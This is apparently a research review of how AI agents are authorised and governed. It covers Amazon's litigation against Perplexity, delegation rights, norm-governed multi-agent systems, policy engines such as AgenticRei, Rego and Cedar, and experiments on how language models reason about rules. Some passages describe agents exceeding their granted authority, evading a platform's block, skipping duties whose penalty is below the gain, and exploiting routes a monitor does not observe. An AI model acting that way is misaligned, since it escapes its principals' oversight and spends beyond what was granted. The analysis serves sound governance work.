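Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September, in which it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking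 law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates conditions its customers have agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords.

### Should courts presume that the agent is authorised?

Wu thinks the Ninth Circuit reached the right result for a reason that will not last. Agents increasingly run on their providers' servers, and whether somebody has committed a federal crime should not depend on which machine runs the software. He proposes that a provider whose agent follows the user's directions should be presumed to share the user's authorisation. A platform could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own ends.

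The exception comes from agency law, which limits an agent's authority to the purpose for which the principal gave it. An English court applied a similar idea in 1834, when it distinguished a servant on his master's errand from one on a "frolic" of his own. If a user asks Perplexity's assistant to buy shoes, her permission covers that purchase, but it would not cover also using her login to collect Amazon's prices for a Perplexity product.

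Amazon never sees the user's instruction, so it may struggle to tell the two apart. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through evidence disclosed in court. That might expose large-scale price collection, but rarely an agent that steered a user towards one shoe seller over another, because the resulting order looks like any other.

Wu does not think that evading Amazon's barrier rebuts the presumption either. The users' passwords remained valid, so Amazon had blocked the software they chose, not the users themselves. But he acknowledges that the Supreme Court has left open whether limits on software count under the statute, and a platform may have good security reasons to block a program even when its user is entitled to access the site.

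### Delegation rights and the AI AGENT Act

*Delegation Rights*, whose model of certified access appeared earlier, defines the right that such users would need. A delegation right is an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy exercise privileges that she already holds, subject to four qualifications:

- It is *revocable*, so the user can end the proxy's access.
- It is *identity-preserving*, so the proxy acts as her representative and does not become a new account holder.
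- It is *scope-limited*, so the proxy can do nothing that she could not do herself.
- It is *mode-specific*, so it concerns only how she uses her existing privileges.

The definition excludes any right to defeat security checks or override access controls. If Amazon's allegations are true, Perplexity's evasion of the barrier would probably fall outside the definition, although Wu would excuse it. If a supplier's website blocked the purchasing agent, Wu's presumption would protect the agent's provider from an anti-hacking claim for getting around the block. Under a delegation right, the company could instead demand that the supplier admit a certified agent, but the agent would have to stay out until the supplier did so.

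A bill in the US Senate would put part of this into law. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July, citing the Hugging Face break-in, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require agents to keep records of their actions and to have authorisation from their users that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. NIST would identify technical standards for authentication between agents and platforms. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that, under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would keep a registry of providers that certify their privacy and security protections.

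Documented authorisation would also narrow apparent authority. A platform that receives a record with a limit of 5,000 euros could not reasonably believe that the agent may spend 8,000. But the bill concerns consumer-facing agents, and the draft's section on delegation is about individuals, so the company and its suppliers would probably have to agree on such records by contract.

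## What did research on norm-governed agent systems build?

Research on norm-governed agent systems built rulebooks that software can execute, and programs that enforce those rules on other programs. A company and its suppliers could use such a rulebook for the records of authorisation that agency law leaves them to arrange. The field took shape in the 1990s, when researchers expected programs with different owners to trade in shared electronic markets. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, call such systems "open", meaning that outsiders do not know how the member programs work inside, the members may not share a goal, and nobody can predict how they will interact. The members were hand-written programs, but the description also fits a market of language-model agents.

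### From social laws to organisations

In the early 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers give a group of programs "social laws", which are sets of prohibitions that let the programs share an environment and still reach their goals, provided they all comply. For example, warehouse robots might have to travel in a fixed direction in each aisle so that they never meet head-on. The law must be strict enough to prevent collisions but loose enough for every robot to reach every shelf. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Designers program the robots to obey the law and nobody enforces it while they run, so the approach works only if the designers control all of the robots.

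An electronic institution keeps its rules outside the agents. Marc Esteva and colleagues devised a language for specifying an institution's roles, the kinds of message that agents can exchange, "scenes" such as registration or an auction, and the obligations that members take on. A program called AMELI then ran the institution, placing a software "governor" in front of each agent to pass on only the messages that the current scene allowed. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that AMELI enforced the rules independently of the agents' internals. A company's gateway works in much the same way, except that AMELI also tracked how far each conversation had got.

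Organisational models cover a wider range of rules. MOISE+, from 2002, specifies a structure of roles and groups, a breakdown of the organisation's goals into "missions", and which roles may or must take on which missions. In the company, a buyer would have to take on the mission of ordering and recording, while a finance officer would be allowed to take on approvals. The software that runs the organisation can refuse to give one agent two incompatible roles, but it cannot make an agent complete a mission.

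OperA, which Virginia Dignum developed at about the same time, relies on contracts. The organisation defines its roles and norms, each agent signs a contract on how it will fill its role, and agents sign further contracts with one another. The contracts can specify sanctions, and trusted agents within the organisation check whether the parties keep to their contracts.

### Blocking a breach or penalising it

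If the purchasing agent tries to order the 8,000-euro machine without approval, regimentation ensures that the attempt fails. Artikis and colleagues explain that in an automated auction, the auction house can either block a forbidden bid or change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect. The company's gateway uses the first method. To use the second, the company could agree with its suppliers that any order above 5,000 euros is void unless the finance department has confirmed it to them directly.

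Omissions, such as a missing ledger entry, are harder to regiment. "Law-governed interaction", a scheme by Minsky and Ungureanu, handles some of them with "enforced obligations", which a dedicated device performs if the agent does not. The gateway could write the date, amount and supplier into the ledger after each order, but it could not explain why the agent chose that supplier.

Artikis and colleagues consider sanctions necessary because there are usually very few opportunities to use regimentation effectively. Sanctions require somebody to detect each violation and respond. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a language for programming the response. In its example, Alice has three seconds to perform a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, the system issues a fine, and Bob then has two seconds to apply it. If Bob fails too, the system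 issues a sanction to remove him. The company could similarly give its procurement team a day to suspend an agent that has missed its ledger deadline, and notify the auditor if the team does nothing.

Sanctions also depend on what the monitor can observe. Let h be everything that happened and o(h) the part that the monitor records. The monitor can establish a violation in h only if

every possible history h′ with o(h′) = o(h) also contains a violation.

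If the company monitors only its gateway, the record looks the same whether the agent buys nothing that day or orders a machine through a supplier's website. The monitor must either miss the violation or raise a false alarm every day the agent buys nothing. A monthly statement from the supplier would show the order, but perhaps only after the cancellation period has ended.

Partial monitoring weakens deterrence as well. Suppose an agent's provider gains g from a breach, the monitor catches a fraction p of breaches, and the penalty is s. If the provider cares only about money, it complies when ps ≥ g. For a gain of 100 euros and a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 500 euros. If the provider can choose a route that the monitor doesn't cover, p is zero and a penalty of any size fails to deter the breach.

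### Agents built to reason about norms

Other researchers put norms inside the agent, so that it could consider them when planning and sometimes break one deliberately. They often started from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen and colleagues presented in 2001, adds obligations as a fourth component.

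Each component of BOID contains if-then rules. The agent starts from its observations, applies the rules in order of priority and discards any conclusion that contradicts an earlier one. Suppose a purchasing agent built this way has three rules:

- Belief: an order for chairs can go to only one supplier.
- Obligation: if the company needs chairs, order them from the approved supplier.
- Desire: if the company needs chairs, order them from the cheapest supplier, which is not approved.

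A "social" agent ranks obligations above desires, so it derives the order from the approved supplier first and drops the cheaper one. A "selfish" agent has the opposite ranking and buys the cheaper chairs. An agent that ranks intentions above obligations will go ahead with the cheap order if it had already committed to the cheap supplier when it learned of the obligation.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) attaches a penalty to each norm. The ledger rule would have five parts: it is an obligation, placing an order triggers it, recording the order fulfils it, the deadline is one day, and the penalty for a violation is c. A planner that subtracts penalties from the value of its goals will skip the ledger entry whenever it gains more than c by doing so. To set c high enough to prevent this, the company would have to estimate the most the agent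 could ever gain from an unrecorded order.

### Power, permission, obligation and sanction in one protocol

Artikis and colleagues specify a society of agents on four levels: what each member can physically do, which institutional powers it has, what it is permitted or obliged to do, and which sanctions follow a violation. They call an action "valid" if the member who performed it had the power to do so at the time. An invalid bid, for example, is a message in the form of a bid that does not change anyone's position.

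One of their two versions uses the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change. Its main principle is that

a fact holds at time T if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since.

Powers, obligations and sanctions are all facts of this kind. Under one rule, for example, a valid call for bids gives its recipients the power to bid. A program can use such rules and a list of observed events to calculate every member's position at any moment.

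Their example is the contract net, a protocol for awarding work by tender. A mapmaker invites three explorers to bid on surveying a region, awards the job to one and waits for a report. The company could request quotations from suppliers in the same way. In the run below, the protocol allows at most two rounds of bidding.

| Time | Event | Change in the normative state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mapmaker calls for bids | All three explorers gain the power to bid |
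| 2 | Explorer 2 bids | Explorer 2 loses the power to bid again |
| 3 | Bidding closes | Explorers 1 and 3 lose the power to bid; the mapmaker gains the power to accept or reject explorer 2's bid, or to start a second round |
| 4 | Explorer 1 bids | None, because the bid is invalid |
| 5 | The mapmaker changes the task and calls for new bids | All three explorers regain the power to bid |
| 6 | Explorer 2 bids | Explorer 2 loses the power to bid again |
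| 7 | Bidding closes | Explorers 1 and 3 lose the power to bid; the mapmaker gains the power to accept or reject explorer 2's bid |
| 8 | The mapmaker awards the job to explorer 2 | The mapmaker has no powers left |
| 9 | The award period ends | Explorer 2 gains the power and the obligation to report |
| 10 | The reporting deadline passes without a report | The obligation ends and the system records a sanction against explorer 2 |

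The sanction is only a mark on explorer 2's record, but a designer could attach a penalty to it, such as losing the power to enter later tenders. The duty to report also has a weakness, because an explorer could fulfil it by sending a report without having surveyed anything. Artikis and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic system would need observable evidence of the work. A ledger entry has the same weakness unless somebody compares it with the supplier's invoice.

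In the contract net, members are permitted to do exactly what they have the power to do. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis 2010) separates permission from power in a protocol for sharing a resource. A chair assigns the resource to the best candidate but may not choose the same member more than three times in a row. A fourth consecutive assignment still takes effect, because the chair has the power to make it, but the system records a sanction against the chair. Members are permitted to request the resource at any time, but a request has no effect while an earlier one from the same member is pending.

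Members can also vote to change some of these rules while the protocol runs. The designer offers four ways of choosing the best candidate, three limits on repeated assignments and two rules on how members may use the resource, which makes 24 possible rulebooks. No member has the power to propose a rulebook that gives priority to a particular use but lets the winner use the resource for something else. A company might let its agents propose lowering their spending limit this way, but it would be unlikely to let them vote to raise it.

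Designers can check a rulebook before any agent runs. The longest run of the contract net with n explorers and r rounds has 2nr + r + n + 5 steps, which is 22 for three explorers and two rounds. A program called the Causal Calculator searched runs of up to that length and found none in which an explorer had to report on a job it had not won. The program was too slow to follow a system in operation, but the event-calculus version was fast enough. *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, by Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues, describes a service that uses the event calculus to work out which actions are possible and permitted at each moment. A purchasing agent could query such a service before choosing a plan.

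### eFLINT and its relatives

eFLINT is a programming language with duties, powers and permissions built in. Researchers in Amsterdam introduced it in 2019 as an executable counterpart to FLINT, a notation from 2016 in which legal experts record their interpretation of a text. A programmer could write the company's ledger duty in one line:

`Duty record-duty Holder agent Claimant finance Related to order Violated when overdue(order)`

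The rule for placing an order would create this duty, and the rule for making a ledger entry would end it.

The language also distinguishes physical actions from institutional ones. In an auction example, a rule links the physical action of raising a hand to the institutional action of placing a bid, and so serves as a counts-as rule. The first raised hand is a bid of the minimum price, 100, and each later one adds a fixed increment. When the auctioneer closes the bidding after five raised hands, the last bidder acquires a duty to pay 100 plus four increments. For a purchasing agent, the tool call would be the physical action and the order would be the institutional one.

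*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* reviews how the language changed as people used it. Since 2023, forbidden actions have always taken effect, and the system has recorded a violation. Before then, programmers had to use a special keyword to force the effect. The change keeps permission separate from power, so a company that wants unapproved orders to be void has to make approval a condition for an order to take effect.

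Another addition lets a fact be true, false or unknown. If a decision depends on an unknown fact, the program stops and prompts for its value. A gateway could then request the officer's decision from the approval system, whereas an engine that denies by default would refuse the order.

The original eFLINT interpreter sometimes settled circular rules in ways that users could not predict. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget, and each may spend it unless the other may. Either agent could be the one allowed to spend, and the rule does not determine which. A 2025 version translates eFLINT into Clingo, an established logic solver, and can show when a rulebook with circular rules has several solutions or none.

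The review covers eleven systems that use eFLINT, mostly prototypes. One generates access-control policies for medical data from privacy law and a consortium's agreement. In another, each agent can consult its own "normative advisor", a separate program that reasons about the rules. The system closest to full commercial use governs data sharing in a Dutch programme for data-driven innovation. Its rulebook had 1,543 lines in April 2026, and the Clingo version took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds to evaluate four test scenarios. That may be fast enough for a data-sharing agreement, but it is slow for a check on every tool call.

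eFLINT has no explicit way to rank conflicting norms. It treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so a programmer cannot simply declare that a plant manager's emergency authorisation outranks a ban on a supplier. It also cannot report which rules and events made a fact true, and an auditor would need that information to trace the provenance of an agent's authority.

Two related languages have narrower purposes. InstAL also represents duties and powers and runs on the same kind of logic solver, but its designers proposed it mainly for modelling institutions and reasoning within multi-agent systems. Symboleo, like eFLINT, is based on Hohfeld's positions, but it covers only contracts. It has the stages of a contract built in, while an eFLINT programmer would have to define them. Researchers have also translated Symboleo into smart contracts, programs that execute agreements on a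 blockchain. For the purchasing agent, Symboleo would suit the agreement with a supplier, while eFLINT could also cover the company's internal rules.

### What can go around a language model?

In their literature review *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare classic multi-agent systems with language-model agents. In a classic system, a norm is an explicit formula, such as a duty to pay a fee on entering a park, and monitors or other agents punish violations. Developers of language-model agents mostly put norms into prompts and training, and rely on the model to correct itself. Bădică and colleagues object that this makes it practically impossible to know what a model's concepts of "harm" or "privacy" are.

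Classic systems also gave agents a richer shared environment. An "artifact" in this literature is a lasting object whose state several agents can observe and change, such as a document with sections that one agent can lock. A language-model agent's tools are usually just functions it can call. A shared ledger that reserves money for two sub-agents is closer to an artifact, because it has to record what each has claimed.

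Whether a component can be reused depends mainly on what information about the agent it requires. AMELI's governors, the role restrictions in MOISE+, the four-level specification and eFLINT's duties all work from observable events, so a company can apply them to a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Sanctions that withdraw a power or a credential also work without access to the agent's internals. According to Boer and Sileno, current agent systems reflect surprisingly little of this research. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to apply it, adapting electronic institutions to groups of language-model agents.

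These components still need events in a form that their rules recognise. Classic agents often used FIPA-ACL, a message standard with a separate field for each message's purpose, such as "request" or "inform". A tool call also states its action and arguments explicitly. But if one language-model agent writes "go ahead with the desks" to another, the message could be an approval, a reminder or a guess. This is another reason to accept approvals only from the approval system.

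Social laws, BOID and planners with penalty costs require an agent whose internal design is known. A language model can be prompted to rank obligations above desires, but it has no separate component that applies the ranking. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) extends this objection to the field's definition of a norm, which assumes a designed cognitive mechanism. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) lists other things language models lack on their own, including a persistent record of what they know, an explicit model of their actions and a strategy for keeping commitments.

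Designers can move some of these parts outside the model. ChatBDI, one of the systems that Bădică and colleagues describe, combines a conventional BDI program with a language model that updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions. A designer could go further and let BOID's ranking rules choose among options that the model proposes. The ranking would then be reliable, but its inputs would still come from the model. If the model wrongly records that a supplier is approved, the agent will order from that supplier and record its obligation as fulfilled.

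## Which working systems impose formal permissions and obligations?

Several production policy engines impose formal permissions on software agents. XACML, an older standard, also imposes obligations, but on the gateway rather than the agent. AgenticRei, a research prototype from 2026, imposes obligations on the agent itself. It is built on Rei, a policy language that Lalana Kagal, Tim Finin and Anupam Joshi published in 2003. Rei's rules are permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. Kagal, Finin, Anupam Joshi and Karuna Joshi presented AgenticRei in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* at an IEEE symposium in Sydney in July 2026.

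### How AgenticRei handles a tool call

Suppose the purchasing agent calls the order tool for the 8,000-euro machine and presents the finance officer's approval. AgenticRei processes the call in three steps.

1. *Extract.* Software between the agent and the tool reduces the call to an actor (the purchasing agent), an action (placing an order) and a resource (this order). It works from the structured call, so it does not have to interpret prose. It also collects any credentials and discards those from issuers that the policy does not trust.
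2. *Evaluate.* An engine outside the model looks for matching rules and answers "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny". A permit can carry obligations.
3. *Apply.* After a permit, the software lets the order go out and adds the text of any obligation to the result that the agent receives. After either of the other answers, the agent receives a message about the violation instead.

A separate component, the obligation manager, stores each obligation with its deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. Messages between agents pass through the same three steps, so the company could also check what its purchasing agent asks of a sub-agent.

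AgenticRei's two negative answers distinguish a ban from a missing grant, whereas Cedar returns "deny" for both. However, AgenticRei also returns "default deny" when the engine crashes or times out, so the company cannot tell from that answer alone whether it should grant a permission or repair the engine.

For each decision, the system logs the rule that matched, the issuers of any credentials, and a hash (a short code computed from the policy files). An auditor can use the hash to find out which version of the rules applied, but not who changed the files or with what authority. The log contains attribute names but not their values, so it would not show that the order was for 8,000 euros.

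### A payments policy in plain rules

The most complete example in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* is a policy for an agent that makes payments. Translated from code, it has six rules:

1. *Prohibition:* the agent must not make a high-value payment.
2. *Permission:* the agent may make a payment if it presents an approval from the treasury.
3. *Priority:* the permission overrides the prohibition.
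4. *Obligation:* an agent that uses the permission must file a currency report with FinCEN, the US financial-crime agency.
5. *Dispensation:* the agent need not file the report if the other party is legally exempt.
6. *Priority:* the dispensation overrides the obligation.

The engine denies everything else by default, so it would refuse a small payment that lacks treasury approval. The designers presumably did not want this, because the accompanying explanation requires approval only for high-value payments. The company would need a seventh rule to permit small ones. The reporting duty is too broad, because the code attaches it to every approved payment, while the explanation limits it to payments above a legal threshold. The 15-day deadline for the report appears only in a comment, which the logic engine does not interpret.

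All three mistakes are easy to fix, but the language's own designers made them in a short demonstration. The designers concede that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that Rei still lacks tools for finding conflicts before a policy takes effect.

### Could existing languages express the same policy?

AgenticRei's designers state that XACML, Rego and Cedar handle only permissions and prohibitions, and they call requirements such as obligations "structurally inexpressible" in engines of this type. This combines two claims. The first is that the languages have no built-in construct for obligations. The second is that obligations cannot be expressed in them at all, which is true only if no combination of a language's features, including its output, can convey one. The languages' documentation supports the first claim for Rego and Cedar but largely contradicts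 the second.

XACML has a built-in construct for obligations. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines an obligation as an operation that the enforcement point, such as the company's gateway, carries out along with the decision. The gateway may let an order through only if it understands every attached obligation and "can and will discharge" it. Obligations can also accompany a refusal, so the gateway could notify the auditor whenever the agent tries to exceed its limit.

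The other payment rules also have XACML equivalents. A policy author can require that an approval come from a named issuer, and can group the prohibition and the permission under a "permit-overrides" method, so that the permission overrides the prohibition. For the dispensation, the author would attach the reporting duty only to a rule about non-exempt parties. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps obligations and lets users define their own methods of combining rules. But it does not standardise what any obligation means, so the policy's author and the gateway's developers have to agree on that.

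The AgenticRei paper does discuss XACML's obligations later. Its objection there, which is narrower and more convincing, is that XACML addresses obligations to the gateway and cannot track them over time.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. It has no keyword for obligations, but Open Policy Agent can return any structured data as its decision, including a list of duties. The purchasing company's rules might look like this:

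```
default allow := false
allow if input.amount <= 5000
allow if finance_approved

duties contains "record the order within a day" if {
    allow
    not ledger_frozen
}
```

The first three lines permit an order if it is within the limit or has an approval. The last rule adds a duty to every permitted order unless the ledger is frozen for an audit, an exception that works as a dispensation. Further rules would define `finance_approved` and `ledger_frozen`. The rule for `finance_approved` could verify the signature on the officer's approval using Rego's functions for checking signed tokens.

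AgenticRei's designers also write that Open Policy Agent resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads bundles of policies. According to the engine's own guidance on conflicts, however, the order of statements makes no difference, "allow" and "deny" have no special meaning, and the policy's author specifies which of them wins. If one rule sets the agent's limit at 5,000 euros and another sets it at 8,000, the engine reports an error, as Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains. Rego can also check the rulebook itself. Open Policy Agent's *Access Control Systems* includes a rule that lists every user who can both create a vendor and pay one, the combination that would let a sub-agent pay a fictitious supplier.

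Cedar comes closest to the designers' description. It returns only "allow" or "deny", and a matching ban always overrides a permission, so the treasury's approval has to be written as an exception inside the ban. But authors can attach annotations to a policy, such as `@duty("record the order within a day")`. Cedar ignores these when making a decision, but other software can read them.

Another method uses deontic logic's definition of obligation, under which an act is obligatory if omitting it is not permitted. The gateway could treat "leave this order unrecorded" as an action and ask Cedar whether the agent may do it. Normally no permit matches, so Cedar denies the omission and the agent must record the order. During an audit freeze, a permit for the omission would act as a dispensation from that duty. With either method, the software around Cedar turns the answer into a duty.

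| Part of the policy | AgenticRei | XACML | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty attached to a permission | Built in, for the agent | Built in, for the gateway | Author adds it to the output | Annotation or second query |
| Dispensation | Built in | Condition on the rule with the duty | Condition on the duty | Permit to omit the act |
| Approval that beats a ban | Priority between two named rules | Method set for a group of rules | Author writes the precedence | Exception inside the ban |
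| Trusted source of an approval | Issuer named in the policy | Issuer named in the policy | Signature check in the policy | Condition on facts the gateway supplies |
| Tracking of deadlines | Separate component | None | None | None |

The last row compares unlike things because AgenticRei's obligation manager is ordinary software that works alongside the rule engine. A company could build a similar component for Open Policy Agent.

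AgenticRei's named priorities are more distinctive. Each is a separate object in the policy, so a higher authority could control who may change it. A policy author could build something similar in Rego by storing priorities as data, but not in Cedar, because its precedence is fixed.

The prototype can also reason about types. In one example, a ban on reading protected health information covers treatment plans once someone has declared them to be such information. A Cedar policy can similarly name a group and match everything beneath it, although the application has to supply the hierarchy. AgenticRei's designers argue that policy writers using Rego or Cedar would have to list each type of record separately, which is too strong a claim for Cedar. In both AgenticRei and Cedar, a type of record that nobody has classified falls outside the ban.

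### Issuing a duty and carrying it out

AgenticRei issues obligations deterministically. Whenever the agent uses a permission with an obligation attached, the software registers the obligation before it returns the result, and nothing the model outputs can prevent this. Performing the obligation, which the designers call "discharge", depends on the agent. The obligation reaches the model as text at the end of a tool result, after the permitted action has already been taken, and the model may overlook it or stop work before acting on it.

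XACML avoids this problem for duties that a gateway can perform without the model, such as notifying the head of security. The agent itself must still perform any duty to give reasons for an order.

AgenticRei currently tracks deadlines and leaves the rest to later audits. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* proposes that the recipient of a report issue a signed digital receipt, which the system would store with the obligation. An auditor could then list every duty issued in a month with its deadline and receipt. A receipt would prove that a report arrived, but not that it was accurate. If no receipt arrives in time, the obligation manager raises its alert, and whoever programs the response decides what happens next. The fallback duty that contrary-to-duty logic was meant to express is therefore written in ordinary code rather than in the policy.

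The evidence for AgenticRei consists of a prototype, a few illustrative policies and preliminary timings on one machine. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every tool call. The rule query took under one millisecond, and communication between programs took the rest. But the prototype only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with a trusted list instead of verifying a signature, so a forged credential that names a trusted issuer would pass. The designers were still connecting the system to production agent software when they published. The prototype supports claims about speed and expressiveness, but the designers report no experiment on how often agents carry out the duties they receive.

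### Authority creep

Authority creep is the gradual growth of an agent's autonomy through small changes that nobody evaluates as a whole. AgenticRei's designers take the idea from an account of AI in financial services. A company introduces an agent as an adviser, then relaxes the confirmation requirements and raises the thresholds step by step. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system, but the company still supervises it like a cautious pilot project. The product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, and when somebody challenges a decision, none of them can reconstruct who authorised it.

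Four 20% increases would raise the purchasing agent's limit from 5,000 euros to 10,368. Each might seem reasonable to the manager who made it, even if the finance director would have refused to double the limit in one step.

The proposed remedy is to put the threshold in the formal policy, so that raising it is a recorded change that needs authorisation. The payments policy does not quite achieve this, because it refers to "high-value" payments without stating an amount. The extraction software labels each payment before the engine receives it. An engineer could therefore increase the agent's autonomy by changing how the software assigns the label, without changing the policy or its hash.

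Even then, four properly authorised increases would double the limit. The company could require a new risk review once the limit is more than, say, 25% above the level that the last review approved. The designers' longer-term answer, which they regard as an open problem, is a procedure that lets a department add to a higher authority's rules but not override them. In Hohfeld's terms, the higher authority would have an immunity against changes to its rules by the department.

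### Four other rule languages for agents

Other research systems also check an agent's actions against formal rules, and their rule languages differ mainly in how much of the agent's history a rule can refer to. A Progent rule covers a single tool call and its arguments, such as an order of at most 5,000 euros. According to Zhou and Zhang, Progent requires approval before a policy expands, so it at least separates using a permission from widening one. An AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event and conditions to test when that event occurs. Its designers apply AgentSpec to programs that write code, robots and autonomous vehicles.

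ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and expresses them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "at every moment" and F for "now or at some later moment", the ledger duty becomes

G(order → F record).

This formula is close to an obligation, but it also needs a deadline. Because the record may appear at "some later moment", a monitor could not report a violation while the agent was still running. ShieldAgent then uses probabilities to judge whether a sequence of actions complies, so its verdict is an estimate, whereas the other three systems apply their rules deterministically.

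*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a language based on Datalog, in which if-then rules derive new facts from recorded ones. The system keeps a graph of which events depended on which others. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's quotation and passes a summary to a second agent, which then requests a payment. A list of messages may not show that the payment request depended on the quotation, but the graph can, and a rule could deny the payment for that reason. The method works only if the system's monitor observes all the relevant events.

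The AgenticRei paper notes that none of these languages has obligations or dispensations. A language that can refer to earlier events could still express some duties as conditions on later actions. For example, the company could refuse any new order while an earlier one is missing from the ledger. This would pressure the agent's operators to fix missing records but would not help with the last order before the agent stops.

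### Rankings of authority inside the model

All these engines apply rules outside the model. A2AS, an industry security framework, instead has the model apply them, mainly by adding rules to the model's input. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, the designers of A2AS acknowledge a weakness they call "security reasoning drift", in which variations in the model's reasoning lead it to misread a rule or follow only part of it.

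AI developers also train models to follow a ranking of authorities. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The versions from late 2025 had five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and no message can override them. Guidelines are defaults that a developer or user can change. Text in web pages, attachments and tool results has no authority unless a ranked source delegates some to it.

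Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" (mostly businesses that build products on the model) and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but the order is not strict, because operators may not turn Claude against the basic interests of its users. An operator can give users more latitude, but no more than the operator has, which resembles the rule of attenuation. Under the constitution, when another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved.

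These rankings contain parts of a theory of institutional power, but they mostly rank the sources of instructions. In the purchasing company, the finance officer and a trainee might both write to the agent as users and so rank equally. The officer's message counts as an approval because of her office, the procedure she followed and the amount of the order. The company can describe those conditions in its instructions to the model, but the model would have to judge from text alone whether the writer is the officer.

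A ranking also provides no clear way to represent an act that fails. Suppose the company's rules accept approvals only through the approval system, and the finance director, who outranks the officer, types "approved" into the chat. Under a theory of powers, her message changes nothing because she used the wrong procedure. Under a ranking, the agent can consider only her seniority, which is a reason to obey. A ranking also doesn't record what each act has changed. An approval creates a permission that lasts until the agent uses it or the officer withdraws it, so the company needs to store it somewhere more durable than a conversation.

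The training is still useful when an action breaks none of the gateway's rules. For example, text on a supplier's website could influence a purchasing agent to place an order that is within its limit. A model that gives no authority to text on web pages might never propose that order.

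## Do language models respect authority structures in experiments?

In experiments, language models usually obey a clear rule against a single, recognisable act. They do worse when a rule forbids a profitable pattern of behaviour, or when the system around them keeps a poor record of what is permitted. This matters to any company that relies on a model's training to handle cases that its gateway's rules do not cover.

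*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses "authorization alignment" to mean that an agent stays within the scope its principal granted in ordinary language, even when nothing enforces the limit and nobody is trying to mislead the agent. By this standard, a purchasing agent that spends 5,200 euros on a machine without approval has failed, even if the company is pleased with the machine.

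### Drawing conclusions from norms

A model that misreads a rule may break it without any tendency to disobey. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 640 short problems in deontic logic, each asking whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4o did best, answering 84% correctly with instructions alone and 97% when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern.

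With instructions alone, GPT-4o accepted the step from "you must" to "you may" in only 57% of problems, although it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The test's wording explains part of this, because some problems expressed permission as "you can choose to". For example, given a duty to look after one's health, GPT-4o refused to conclude that one can choose to do so. That seems right, since "can choose to" normally implies that one may also refrain.

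The results on "or" are more worrying for a permission system. The models tended to infer "You may eat cake or cookies" from "You may eat cake", and to infer permission for each option from permission for "one or the other". Together, these two inferences would turn permission to order chairs into permission to transfer the company's cash. Ozeki and colleagues tested them separately, so it is unclear whether a model would combine them.

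GPT-4o also accepted Ross's paradox in 60% of problems. For instance, from a duty to pay one's taxes, it inferred a duty to pay them or evade them. This inference is valid in standard deontic logic, but the test counts it as a mistake because it conflicts with ordinary intuition. GPT-4o made no such mistakes after seeing solved examples, but one of those examples was Ross's puzzle about the letter.

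GPT-4o also scored higher when the statements agreed with common sense (94%) than when they contradicted it (72%). A model may therefore reason less reliably about company rules that look odd out of context, such as one requiring an agent to buy from the more expensive of two suppliers because of a contract it has never seen.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models on Wason's selection task, a psychology puzzle about which cases to check for a breach of a rule. To check the ledger rule, an auditor should look at the orders that went out and the gaps in the ledger, because checking existing entries won't show whether any are missing. In one sample problem, a guard must unlock a door when it is sunny. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3 models correctly chose to check the sunny day and the guard who left. Three others, including Llama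 3.3 70B, checked the guard who had unlocked the door instead of the one who left.

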